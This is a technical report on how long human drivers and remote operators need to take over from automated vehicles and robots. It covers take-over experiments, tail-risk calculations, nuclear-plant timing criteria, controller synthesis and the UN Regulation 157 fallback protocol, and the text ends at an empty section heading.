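Most take-overs in a reliable car would probably be routine, such as leaving the motorway at a planned exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied these take-overs with 26 drivers in a simulator, who either read a newspaper or monitored the system until it asked them to resume control. Drivers who were reading took longer to respond, and their times varied more. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At the simulated speed of 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. The researchers advised designers to consider the whole range, not just the average, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

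A driver who took 25.7 seconds with no deadline might have resumed control in 5 if necessary. These times show how long people take when they are comfortable, so they are useful for planning a routine handover but do not show how fast a slow driver can respond.

Drivers take longer still when they start the take-over themselves. Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020), in *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, had 16 people search for arrows on a laptop while a simulated car drove. In some trials a voice asked them to take over, and in others they had to start the take-over themselves after 280 searches. There was no time limit, and they took back only the steering. On average, they gripped the wheel and pressed a button 4.98 seconds after the car asked, and 9.51 seconds after stopping the task when they started the take-over themselves.

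The standard deviation for requested take-over times was 4.82 seconds, almost as large as the average. Since these times can't be negative, such a large spread suggests that most people were fairly quick and a few were very slow.

Letting drivers take control whenever they feel ready may not be safe. Maggi and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which drivers who judged themselves ready were sometimes not ready enough. A driver can be awake and press the button to take over without having seen a motorcycle behind them.

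### How long control takes to settle

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured what happened after drivers took over in a simulator. The automation switched off either at fixed intervals or at times that depended on where the driver was looking. Their vehicle and eye-tracking measures gave a figure of about 15 seconds, which Maggi and colleagues interpret as the time drivers needed to stabilise the car's path. But Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues* reports that drivers in the same research took 35 to 40 seconds to gain stable sideways control at 70 mph, during which a car travels more than a kilometre.

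How long drivers take to resume control depends on how recovery is measured. Van Dintel describes one study in which drivers' rapid steering corrections took up to 40 seconds to return to normal, and another in which the car's wandering within its lane settled after 6 to 9 seconds. These results are compatible because a driver can hold the lane well by making many small corrections, but this takes more effort than usual and may leave little attention for anything else.

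Drivers also take time to return their full attention to the road. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, 30 people rode on public roads in a car that appeared to drive itself but was driven by a hidden person, a method called *Wizard of Oz*. When asked to take over, they often looked first at the instruments instead of the road. Their attention to the road ahead took at least 15 seconds to return to the level of manual driving, so some may have taken control before they knew what was in front of them.

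Not every robot needs this last stage. After taking over, an operator can leave a stationary arm still while studying the scene, but must stabilise a drone in gusty wind at once.

### Who responds slowly, and why

A safe design has to cope with the slowest people it relies on. In the studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean take-over time was typically 1.123 times the median, because a few slow responses pull the mean up. If individual times follow a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithms form a bell curve), this ratio fixes its shape, since

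mean / median = exp(σ²/2), which gives σ ≈ 0.48

With a mean of 2.72 seconds, the median is then 2.42 seconds. One driver in twenty would need more than 5.3 seconds, and one in a hundred more than 7.4. These figures are only illustrative, because they treat very different experiments as one, and the real distribution could have a longer tail because some drivers fall asleep.

Drivers who had closed their eyes for an experiment took about 1.2 seconds longer to resume control than alert drivers, but closing one's eyes is not the same as sleeping. Zhang and colleagues could not estimate the effect of drowsiness because few studies recorded it. They suggest that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a sleeping driver, which don't show up in averages.

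**Long spells of automation.** Simulator studies have found worse driving after longer automated spells. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues) tested this with 17 drivers on a test track, where they took over before a road-work zone. After both short and long spells, every driver switched off the automation well before the zone, and nobody crashed. Speeds and accelerations rose only slightly. These results may differ from the simulator findings because the track was more realistic, or because the drivers had more time between the request and the hazard.

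Older people react more slowly in laboratory tests, yet Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on take-over time, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers may be more cautious or less absorbed in other tasks. Few studies have tested drivers over 80.

Drivers took longer to resume control when a task had occupied their eyes or hands. Tasks that were only mentally demanding had no clear effect on the average time, though Zhang and colleagues note experiments in which heavier mental workload led to fast but hazardous braking or steering.

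Designers can reduce some of these delays by keeping drivers partly involved. Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues (2021), in *Keeping the driver in the loop in conditionally automated driving*, gave 88 drivers a visual task either on the windscreen or on a tablet near the gear lever. Some drivers also had to drive manually for four spells of about 30 seconds. After 13 minutes, all of them faced a crash beyond a bend, 4.8 seconds ahead. Drivers who had both the windscreen display and the manual spells reacted 0.55 seconds faster than drivers who had neither, and their steering varied 37% less. However, someone who has to drive every few minutes can't concentrate on other work, which was much of the reason for freeing them from driving.

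### Evidence from real roads

Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) write in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* that earlier road studies suggest drivers respond faster on the road than in simulators, and faster still after several rides. They also mention road research from 2025 in which drivers became confused about the car's mode after leaving Level 3.

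In their own experiment, eight professional driving assessors each rode through traffic jams on Dutch roads in the back of a Wizard of Oz car, with a dummy steering wheel and a screen that showed the road ahead. The experimenters told them they could take their eyes off the road. Together, they received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent take-over requests, and took over another 43 times without a request.

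Most drivers kept watching anyway. One said, "Hands-off, brain-off; for me that doesn't work". Drivers often wanted to know why the car had requested a takeover, and some were confused when they could see no reason. A driver who does not know the cause has to search for it, which takes attention away from the rest of the scene. A request that names the cause, such as a tunnel ahead, might shorten that search.

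These assessors check mirrors as part of their job and had to think aloud throughout, so ordinary drivers would probably watch less. The study also didn't measure how well people drive after taking over, because the participants only pressed buttons while the hidden driver kept control.

### Taking over from a distance

A remote operator goes through the same steps, but the times may be very different. Their hands may already be beside the controls, which saves time. Understanding the scene is likely to take longer, because they see only what the cameras cover and cannot feel the robot move. An operator who supervises several robots may also have to work out which one needs help and what task it was performing.

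The Dutch assessors' car gives only a limited idea of remote operation. They watched the road ahead on a television and the mirrors on small monitors, and one said the set-up tempted him not to look around. Unlike a remote operator, though, they could still see real traffic through the side windows and feel the car brake.

The video link adds delay. If a signal takes 0.2 seconds in each direction, the request reaches the operator 0.2 seconds late, and the operator's first command takes another 0.2 seconds to reach the robot. The robot therefore receives help 0.4 seconds later than it would from someone on board. At 10 metres per second, it travels another 4 metres in that time.

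Delay may do more harm once the operator starts to steer. The operator responds to an old picture, and each correction takes effect later still, so they may keep correcting an error that is already gone and push the robot too far the other way. They can avoid this by making a small movement, waiting to see the result, and moving again. This works for a slow robot arm but not for a car in traffic. Take-over times from people sitting in cars are therefore a poor basis for a remote operator's time budget. Engineers need to measure remote take-over times with the actual cameras, link and workload.

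### What simulators cannot show

Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. Participants can't get hurt in a simulator, so they may feel less need to hurry and respond more slowly than real drivers. But they also know that someone is observing them, and they have often practised the take-over minutes before, which could make them faster than a commuter who has used the system uneventfully for a year. It isn't clear whether simulator times are too long or too short overall. Zhang and colleagues think that simulator studies may still show correctly what slows people down, even if the exact times are wrong.

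Small experiments also cannot measure rare failures, whether in a simulator or on a road. If each take-over fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent take-overs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Even if all 4,556 participants had taken over once without failing, the true failure rate could be as high as 1 in 1,500. To show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 take-overs fail, researchers would need about 300,000 take-overs without a failure, by people as tired, bored and unpractised as the real operators.

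## How to work out whether there is enough time to hand over

There is enough time to hand over only if the time margin (the time budget minus the time required) is not negative. A designer has to estimate both times before anyone uses the robot, and both vary. The budget depends on how far ahead the robot predicts a problem and how fast it is moving. The time required differs between people, and from day to day for the same person.

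### What uses up the time

If a machine foresees its limit at distance d, travels at speed v and takes time c to confirm the problem before it calls, then

time budget = d / v − c

If the machine can confirm a problem instantly, a 10-second budget requires it to foresee its limit 167 metres ahead at 60 km/h and 361 metres ahead at 130 km/h. The formula also gives a maximum speed. If the sensors recognise an obstacle reliably at 200 metres and the operator needs 10 seconds, the car can travel at no more than 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. If the machine needs a second to confirm that the obstacle is real, the maximum drops to about 65 km/h.

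The time required runs from noticing the request to stabilising the robot, plus any wait while a remote operator finishes with another robot. Suppose a delivery robot moving at 2 metres per second recognises a blocked path 40 metres ahead, which gives a budget of 20 seconds. Its operator is busy with another robot for 15 more seconds, then needs 1 second to notice the call, 6 to understand the camera images, 1 to act and 2 to steady the robot. The total is 25 seconds, which leaves a margin of −5. If the operator did everything after the wait twice as fast, the total would still be 20 seconds and the margin zero. Halving the robot's speed instead would double the budget to 40 seconds and leave a margin of 15.

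In a car, the manoeuvre itself can take up much of the budget. A driver who brakes to a stop at a steady deceleration a covers a distance of v²/2a while braking, so a budget of B seconds leaves only

B − v / 2a

seconds in which to respond. With firm braking of 5 m/s², a 10-second budget leaves 8.3 seconds at 60 km/h but 6.4 seconds at 130 km/h.

### Why the slowest operators matter most

Suppose that operators' response times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 2.5 seconds, and that the logarithms of the times have a standard deviation of 0.6. These numbers are invented, though the median is close to the averages from the take-over experiments described earlier. The share of operators who need longer than t seconds is

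P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(t / 2.5) / 0.6)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The mean of this distribution is 3.0 seconds.

| Time allowed for the response | Time to spare at the mean | Operators who are too late |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 2 s | 12% |
| 7 s | 4 s | 4% |
| 10 s | 7 s | 1% |

With 5 seconds to take over, one operator in eight would be late, even though the mean takeover time is comfortably shorter. Whether the handover is safe therefore depends on the tail of the distribution. In the braking example, the 10-second budget left 8.3 seconds at 60 km/h, which would be too short for about 2% of drivers. At 130 km/h, the same budget would be too short for about 6%.

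Each extra second in the time budget also reduces the share of late responses by less than the one before. The designer would have to allow 16 seconds to keep late responses to one in a thousand, and 23 seconds to keep them to one in ten thousand. No car can foresee every obstacle that far ahead at motorway speed, so the fallback has to cover the operators who respond late.

Making takeover times more consistent helps at least as much as making them shorter. With 10 seconds allowed, cutting the median time by a fifth reduces the share of late takeovers from 1% to about 0.4%, while cutting the spread (the 0.6) by a fifth reduces it to about 0.2%. A designer can narrow the spread by, for example, checking that the driver is awake and has nothing in their hands.

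The response times for this calculation have to come from tests that gave people about as much time to take over as the robot will, because people respond sooner when they have less time.

Nuclear safety analysts use the same tail. One of their methods, HCR/ORE (Human Cognitive Reliability/Operator Reliability Experiment), gives the probability that a control-room crew fails to respond in time as

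P = 1 − Φ(ln(T / T½) / σ)

where T½ is the crew's median response time. As Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* explains, T is the time window minus the time needed to carry out the actions once the crew has identified them. Analysts subtract that manipulation time for the same reason that a car designer has to subtract the braking.

### How nuclear plants compare the two times

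In 1978 US regulators began considering when a reactor's designers may rely on a person to act. Existing plants relied on operators to respond to certain disturbances. In some reactors, operators had to switch the emergency cooling from one water source to another by hand after a pipe break, and the time this took depended on the size of the break, according to NRC's *Item B-17*. The regulators wanted a time criterion for relying on operators that would also determine when a safety system has to start automatically.

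The 1984 edition of the American Nuclear Society's standard 58.8 set simple timing rules with conservative margins for early design work, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*. If the rules left too little time for a person to act, the designer had to automate the action. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to identify, calculate, validate and keep track of the time requirements for such actions. In Britain, ONR's guide for nuclear inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems*, works from a 30-minute design assumption, far longer than the seconds a driver gets, and treats operator action within those 30 minutes as a separate matter.

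The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out the comparison in most detail in NUREG-1852, its 2007 report on what operators do by hand after a fire. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant damaged the cables of safety equipment and of its backups together. New rules then required plants to keep the two sets of cables apart, for instance with a barrier that resists fire for three hours. Some plants later relied instead on people going to the equipment and operating it by hand. The NRC needed to know when a person could replace a barrier, and a designer who makes a driver the backup for a computer faces much the same question.

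The analysis uses a timeline. T₀ is the moment when someone or something detects the fire, T₁ the end of diagnosis, T₂ the end of the manual actions, and T₃ the point by which they must be complete. An action is *feasible* if a crew can demonstrate it within the time available. It is *reliable* only if there is also enough extra time for what the demonstration leaves out:

T₂ + extra time ≤ T₃

The NRC also uses the term "time margin" for the extra time, but means an allowance that the plant must show in advance. This report uses the term for whatever time is left over.

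The extra time covers three kinds of uncertainty. Fires differ, and a fast one may disable equipment before anyone can reach it. Conditions may be worse than in the drill, with a locked door, a stiff handwheel, smoke, noise, water on the floor, or a worker who starts from the far side of the plant. People also differ in strength, memory, teamwork, and how they cope with pressure or wearing a breathing mask. Take-over experiments leave out similar complications, such as a child shouting in the back seat.

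In work for a rule that it later abandoned, the NRC found that allowing twice the time a crew takes in a demonstration would reasonably cover the uncertainties. A crew that takes 12 minutes would then need 24 minutes available. NUREG-1852 includes this factor of 2 as an illustration and does not require it.

Allowing twice the median response time may be too little for a driver. If response times are lognormal, the share of people who need more than twice the median is 1 − Φ(ln 2 / σ), which is about 1% when σ is 0.3 but 12% when σ is 0.6. Doubling the median therefore suits people who all respond in much the same time, such as drilled crews following a written procedure, better than it suits the general public.

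Three other parts of the nuclear method carry over better, including the rule for choosing a crew. At least one established crew, picked at random, must carry out the demonstration, and the plant may not choose only from crews fresh from training. Take-over experiments break this rule when they test the same people repeatedly.

To find the shortest T₃, an analyst also has to look for the worst moment for equipment to fail, which is not always the earliest. If cooling water stops before a diesel generator starts, the operators can leave the generator off and save it for later. But if the water stops while the generator is running under load, the generator may be ruined within three minutes. Similarly, losing a camera is less urgent when a robot arm is parked than when it is holding a heavy part.

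The method also requires that the operator have no conflicting duties. Someone who may have to operate a valve during a fire must not belong to the fire brigade on the same shift. By the same standard, if a designer counts on a remote operator to respond within 20 seconds, that operator should not be helping another robot when the call comes.

The timings are only as reliable as the method analysts use to collect them. Choi, Kang and Jung (2024) collected timings for a Korean plant by interviewing operators. NUREG-1852 accepts judgment and talking through a task as a start, but calls for a demonstration to support them.

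The NRC also recognises that its yes-or-no method may not work when the actions are complicated and the time available is short, by which it means tens of minutes at most, because the variation is too large compared with the margin. Every urgent take-over in a car allows far less time than that. The same calculation still applies to cars, but a designer has to estimate how many people will be late instead of declaring that there is enough time.

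### Building the warning into the controller

Some engineers have tried to make timely warning a mathematical property of the machine. In *reactive synthesis*, an algorithm generates a controller from a list of rules in formal logic, such as "two cars never occupy the same position", and the result provably obeys them. Sometimes no such controller exists, because other road users could force a violation whatever the car did. Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, generate a controller for these cases that drives by itself most of the time and calls a human when it has to. It must meet four conditions:

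- **Monitoring.** It decides whether to call from what it has observed so far, without relying on predictions.
- **Minimal intervention.** It keeps the cost of calls low, taking into account how likely a failure is and how long the human would have to stay in control.
- **Prescience.** It calls at least T time steps before any unsafe state.
- **Conditional correctness.** It stays safe as long as it has not called, and for T − 1 steps after a call.

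F(q) is true if state q is unsafe, and R_T(q) is the set of states reachable from q within T − 1 steps. If the controller calls in state q, F(q′) must be false for every q′ in R_T(q). With half-second steps and T = 14, an unsafe state can occur no sooner than 7 seconds after the call.

In the main example, car A has to follow car B and keep it in sight on a road divided into squares. Car C can pull in between them and block both the view and the way forward, and A cannot prevent this. The algorithm works out which moves by B and C could lead to this and monitors for them. With T = 1, it found three such moves from the starting position. If the other cars make one of these moves, the controller calls the driver. Otherwise, car A carries on alone. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) points out that a controller that watches what the others actually do has the advantage of not raising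 an alarm merely because the worst case is possible.

The proof models the human very simply, with one fixed T for each driver, whether alert or drowsy. Li and colleagues assume that the human takes over "during or after" the protected T − 1 steps. If the human takes over after them, nothing guarantees safety in the meantime. The proof also doesn't cover what the human does next, since the model lets the driver respond to traffic in any way. In the lognormal example, a controller with a 7-second warning would meet all four conditions, but 4% of drivers would still be late.

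It is easy to choose a T that is too small. Li and colleagues cite reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds from a 1982 study of how people react to things on the road while driving. Someone who has been reading needs longer, and in the lognormal example half of all operators would miss a 2.5-second deadline. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (2015) presents a later approach that generates controllers that allow for uncertain and imperfect interaction with the operator.

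### Deciding whether to wait

A machine can ask its operator for a decision, wait for a while and, if no answer comes, make the decision itself or ask someone else before time runs out. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, call such a plan a *transfer-of-control strategy*. Choosing one means weighing the better decision that a person might make against the harm from the delay and the disruption to others who depend on the outcome.

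A small example with invented values shows how this works. A delivery robot has stopped at some roadworks and could ask its operator for a route. The operator's choice would be worth 100 points and the robot's own choice 60, and each second of waiting costs 2 points because the robot is blocking the pavement. The robot will wait for at most 10 seconds. If the operator answers, it takes 3 seconds on average. With a 90% chance of an answer, asking is worth

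0.9 × (100 − 6) + 0.1 × (60 − 20) = 88.6

which is well above the 60 points for acting at once. With a 20% chance, asking is worth only 50.8, and the robot should get on with it. The two options are equal at a chance of about 37%. A robot with some idea of whether its operator is at the desk can therefore make a better choice than one that always waits 10 seconds.

Scerri and colleagues tried the idea in Electric Elves, a set of software agents that helped a research group at the University of Southern California with its daily activities for more than six months. The agents chose their strategies with *Markov decision processes*, a mathematical method for planning a series of steps with uncertain outcomes. They made many thousands of decisions about who should be in control, and often moved control several times over a single matter because a user had not responded. Users sometimes wanted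 to influence this reasoning, for example to ensure that certain decisions always came to them.

Leaving an office message unanswered does a little more harm with every minute, whereas waiting in a car may do almost no harm for 9 seconds and enormous harm after the tenth. The method can represent such a jump, and the best strategy is then to stop waiting while the car can still do something useful. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) mention later extensions to time-critical and interruptible actions. They also warn that handing a decision to a person does no good if the person lacks the time, context or expertise to make it. In the delivery example, the operator's choice is worth 100 points only if the operator has understood where the robot is.

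### A rule that prices the switch

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, ask when a change of control is worth what it costs. Despite the title, their rule, called Flip-Team, is for traded control, because only one party is in control at any moment. It uses four quantities:

- Δ is the expected future cost if the machine keeps control, minus the expected future cost if the human has it.
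- h is the cost to the human of taking over, such as the effort of switching attention.
- a is the cost on the machine's side of a transfer.
- p is the *override propensity*, the probability that the human takes over when the machine has not asked.

While the machine is in control, the rule is as follows:

- If Δ < h/p and Δ ≤ a/(1 − p), the machine keeps control.
- If h/p ≤ Δ ≤ a/(1 − p), the human should take over unprompted.
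- Otherwise, the two hand over by agreement.

The thresholds come from comparing savings with costs. An unprompted attempt succeeds with probability p, so on average it saves pΔ, and it is worthwhile if this exceeds h. If the machine also agrees to hand over, the transfer becomes certain. That saves a further (1 − p)Δ, which has to exceed a. There is room for unprompted take-overs only if the lower threshold is no higher than the upper one, which requires

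p ≥ p* = h / (h + a)

With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, p* is 0.6. For a human with p = 0.7, the thresholds are 0.43 and 0.67.

Below p*, the published conditions don't always lead to the lowest-cost option. With the same costs, p = 0.3 and Δ = 0.4, they call for an agreed handover, which costs h + a = 0.5 and saves only 0.4. Comparing the options directly shows that for a human with p below p*, the machine should hand over only when Δ exceeds h + a.

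An operator in released traded control is not watching, so p is close to zero. This makes the threshold h/p so high that it rules out unprompted take-overs, and safety depends on agreed handovers. In Flip-Team, agreed handovers always succeed and take effect at the next time step. The rule includes a penalty for switching but no take-over delay.

Banik and Hovakimyan simulated a small drone descending to a target height, with one algorithm acting as the machine and another as the human. The descent lasted 3 seconds, in time steps of a tenth of a second. An average driver asked to take over at the start would have done so only just before the descent ended.

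Flip-Team had a total cost of 40.5, which was 6% lower than when the simulated human flew throughout (43.2) and 11% lower than when the machine did (45.6). (The paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%, which do not match its results.) A cruder rule, which gave the human control whenever the drone was too far off target, had a total cost of 55.3, higher than never switching. So handing control to the human whenever performance drops can be worse than leaving the machine in control, at least in this simulation.

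Banik and Hovakimyan set p by hand, at 0.3, then 0.7, then 0.4 during the descent. They propose estimating it from how often a person steps in, but they have not yet calibrated it on people. Someone adapting the rule to released control would need to replace p with the probability that the operator has taken over by a given time after a request, and to account for the harm from the machine's mistakes until then.

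### Earlier requests bring more false alarms

Calling sooner gives late responders more time to take over. But the further ahead the machine has to predict, the more often the problem will resolve itself. A car drifting towards the lane may drift back, and a lorry blocking the way may move.

Suppose that at each second, a developing problem has an 80% chance of continuing and a 20% chance of going away. A request t seconds ahead is then necessary with probability 0.8ᵗ. Combining this with the invented response times gives:

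| Warning time | Operators who are too late | Requests for each one that is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 12% | 3.1 |
| 7 s | 4% | 4.8 |
| 10 s | 1% | 9.3 |

Lengthening the warning from 5 to 10 seconds nearly eliminates late responses but triples the number of calls. For each real problem, it prevents about 0.11 late responses and adds about 6 needless calls. On these figures, the longer warning is worthwhile if a late response is more than about 55 times as bad as a needless call, as a motorway crash surely is.

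That arithmetic assumes that operators respond as quickly to the ninth call as to the first. If false alarms slow them down, the 1% in the table goes back up. A designer most needs to know how quickly it does so, and can only measure that in tests with real false alarms over weeks of use.

Li and colleagues handle the trade-off with a weight for each point at which the controller could call. Unless the next state is already a failure, the weight is

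penalty × steps to the nearest failure / number of moves open to the other road users

and the algorithm picks the set of calling points with the lowest total. With a penalty of 0.1 and four possible moves, a call 2 steps ahead has a weight of 0.05 and a call 6 steps ahead 0.15. Early calls are therefore expensive, and the controller tends to call as late as T allows. This keeps needless calls down, but it also means that T has to contain all the time that a slow operator needs, because the algorithm has no reason to add any.

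A machine could also split the request in two, with a quiet notice that a take-over may be coming and a firm request once the take-over is certain. Drivers respond faster when they can anticipate a request. A false alarm would also be less disruptive, though the notice would still interrupt whatever the operator is doing.

### When nobody knows the budget

All of these calculations need a time budget, which the machine can often determine only when the trouble starts. A pedestrian at the kerb, for example, may step out in two seconds or not at all. De Winter and colleagues observed in 2022 that computer vision could not yet detect and interpret the social cues of pedestrians and cyclists, which human drivers use to judge how much time is left.

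Uncertainty about the budget makes a handover riskier even if the typical budget stays the same. Suppose that the budget is also lognormal, with a median of 10 seconds and the same spread of 0.6 as the response times. If the two vary independently, the share of late responses is

1 − Φ(ln(10 / 2.5) / √(0.6² + 0.6²))

or about 5%, compared with 1% for a budget of exactly 10 seconds. The long budgets do not make up for the short ones, because an operator who was already in time gains nothing from extra seconds.

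Formal synthesis has the same problem. It guarantees T steps' warning only for the moves that the engineers put into the model. If a mattress falls off a lorry and the model doesn't include that event, the controller may not call for the human to take over.

The nuclear industry's approach is to plan for the shortest time that could credibly be available. On a motorway with a barrier and no pedestrians, that may still be enough for a driver. On a street with parked cars, a robot might have a clear view of only 8 metres. To give its operator 10 seconds, it would have to travel at 0.8 metres per second, which is slower than walking pace.

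## What the robot does when nobody takes over

A longer time margin makes late responses rarer but never eliminates them. With the invented response times from the margin calculation, 10 seconds is too short for 1% of operators, and reducing that to one in 100,000 would take 32 seconds. Those figures cover only operators who eventually respond. An operator who has fainted or left the desk never does, so if one request in 10,000 reaches nobody, at least one in 10,000 will fail however long the margin is.

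If 100,000 cars each make one request a day and 1% of requests get no response in time, 1,000 cars a day have to reach safety by themselves. If their fallback ends in harm once in 1,000 uses, the chance that a request goes unanswered and ends in harm is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. A 10-second budget with a fallback thus gives the same chance as a 32-second budget without one. The multiplication assumes that the two failures are independent, which they may not be. Fog, for example, can slow a driver's understanding of the road and also make it hard for the car to find a place to stop.

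### Planning for a handover that fails

Whether a fallback works depends on what state the robot is in when nobody responds, so the robot has to plan for that before it asks a person to take over. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, calls a system *semi-autonomous* if it can work alone under some conditions but may need a person to complete its task. He requires such plans to keep the system in a *live state*, meaning that it can still reach its goal, with a person's help if necessary. A system that can no longer reach its goal even with help is in a *dead end*. When the Mars rover Curiosity detects certain irregularities, it enters a safe mode and waits for engineers on Earth to make a new plan. It stays in a live state during safe mode because it keeps its battery charged and stays in contact. It would be in a dead end if its battery went flat and it could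 not recharge it.

A semi-autonomous system is *strong* if its plans take human actions into account and it always stays in a safe state, given a model of how people behave. A realistic model includes human delays and mistakes. The Mars rover Curiosity is not strong, because its planning does not take human actions into account. Its designers may nevertheless be able to show that it will stay in a live state.

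*Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) applies the idea to a car that can drive itself on only some roads. Each state in the model combines a location with who has control there. A road that the car cannot drive is a dead end if the car has control, but not if the human does. Attempts to transfer control can fail, so the planner cannot assume that the human will have taken over by the next junction.

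A small example with invented numbers shows what this changes. A car can take three routes:

| Route | Journey time | If the driver does not take over |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 20 min | The car enters a narrow road that it cannot drive, with nowhere to stop first |
| Past a lay-by | 26 min | The car waits in the lay-by for about 10 minutes |
| Motorway | 35 min | No handover is necessary |

Suppose 5% of handovers fail. A planner that minimises expected journey time has to assign a time penalty to being stranded. If the penalty is 60 minutes, the expected time is 20 + 0.05 × 60 = 23 minutes for the direct route and 26 + 0.05 × 10 = 26.5 minutes for the lay-by route, so the planner chooses the direct route. A strong planner first rules out the direct route, because a failed handover there leads to a dead end, and then picks the faster of the other two. Zilberstein proposes the same order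 of priorities, in which the planner first ensures that it stays in a live state and then minimises cost.

The first planner would also choose the lay-by if the penalty for being stranded were above 130 minutes. If engineers improved the handover so that only 1% of attempts failed, the penalty would have to be above 610 minutes. A more reliable handover therefore makes this planner more likely to choose a route on which a failed handover would strand the car.

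The guarantee depends on its assumptions. Wray and colleagues assume that the car can always abandon a handover safely by pulling over. A designer has to establish that this is true on a real road, where the lay-by may be full. Zilberstein's definition assumes that a person will act eventually. A live state can also be unsafe. A car that has stopped undamaged in the fast lane is in a live state because it can still reach its destination if somebody drives it, but a lorry could hit it first.

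### The protocol for automated lane keeping

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out a full protocol for when the driver doesn't answer a request to take over. It covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane without further input from the driver. The original text limited these cars to 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023 allows 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a regulations database page, summarises later amendments up to June 2025, and none of the summaries mentions a change to the timings or braking limits below.

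The regulation calls the fallback a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, more often known as a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The steps are as follows:

1. **Check the driver.** The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened. The car must also have found at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it hasn't, it gives a warning, and makes a take-over request if the warning has gone on for 15 seconds. It makes a request without that delay if the driver unbuckles or leaves the seat for more than a second.
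2. **Make the request.** The car uses a visual signal together with sound or vibration, and switches off any film or email on its built-in displays. It keeps driving and may slow down.
3. **Escalate.** Within 4 seconds the signal must become more insistent and, if the car is moving, include vibration or another signal that the driver can feel.
4. **Wait.** The car normally has to give the driver at least 10 seconds from the start of the request before it begins the minimal-risk manoeuvre.
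5. **Stop.** The car turns on its hazard lights and slows down, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². It must stop in the least risky place it can reach, and cannot move off again without manual input.

The driver can still take over during the last step. Taking hold of the wheel is enough only if the car also detects that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Otherwise, the driver has to override the car by steering, braking or accelerating. This gives some protection against a driver who wakes up and grabs the wheel.

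For an event that the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the request must come early enough for an ignored request to end in a standstill before the exit. If the car holds speed v during a wait of w seconds and then brakes at a, it needs a distance of

v · w + v² / 2a

If a car waits 10 seconds after a takeover request and then brakes at 4 m/s², it travels about 200 metres before stopping at an initial speed of 60 km/h, and about 520 metres at 130 km/h. At the higher speed, it stops 19 seconds after the request.

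Sudden events leave no time for this sequence. Without braking, a car at 130 km/h that detects a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead would hit it in 5.5 seconds, well before the wait was over. The car therefore has to brake as part of its ordinary driving, at about 3.3 m/s², whether or not the driver responds. The regulation requires it to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates. If braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent a collision, the car carries out an *emergency manoeuvre*, in which it brakes as hard as necessary or swerves, then continues to drive itself. The regulation thus requires the car to try to avoid a crash without the driver's help, whereas drivers in the take-over experiments described earlier had to avoid it themselves.

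The other exception is for severe faults, such as the loss of an essential electronic control unit. The car may then start the minimal-risk manoeuvre at once and brake harder than 4 m/s². Manufacturers must declare in advance which faults will cause this.

A driver who collapsed just after showing both signs of availability could still count as available for another 30 seconds. With a further 15 seconds of warning and 10 of waiting, the car might travel for 55 seconds, or 2 kilometres at 130 km/h, before it began to stop. That is tolerable as long as the car can drive the road ahead by itself. But the availability check shows only that someone is awake and in the seat. A driver absorbed in a novel also blinks, and may not know what the traffic is doing.

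For a remote operator, the equivalent check has to cover both the connection and the person. Regular signals between the robot and the operator's desk show that the link works, but not whether the operator is there. Asking the operator to press a key now and then would detect an absence, but it would also interrupt the other work that releasing control was supposed to make possible.

### What changed in 2026

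In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by a company that sells vehicle software, explains that the rules separate features that need a person to take over on request from features that do not. A feature that needs a person must check that they are ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", meaning a safe and controlled state. This extends the principle of Regulation 157 to automated driving in general.

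These rules do not yet replace the older protocol. The Secretary-General received the draft of the new Regulation 185 on 28 July 2026, according to a United Nations notice (2026). Countries have six months from the notice to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before 2027. A related proposal would exempt from Regulation 157 any lane-keeping system already approved under the new rules (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments*, 2026). Manufacturers of such systems could then choose which regulation to follow.

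### When standing still is not safe

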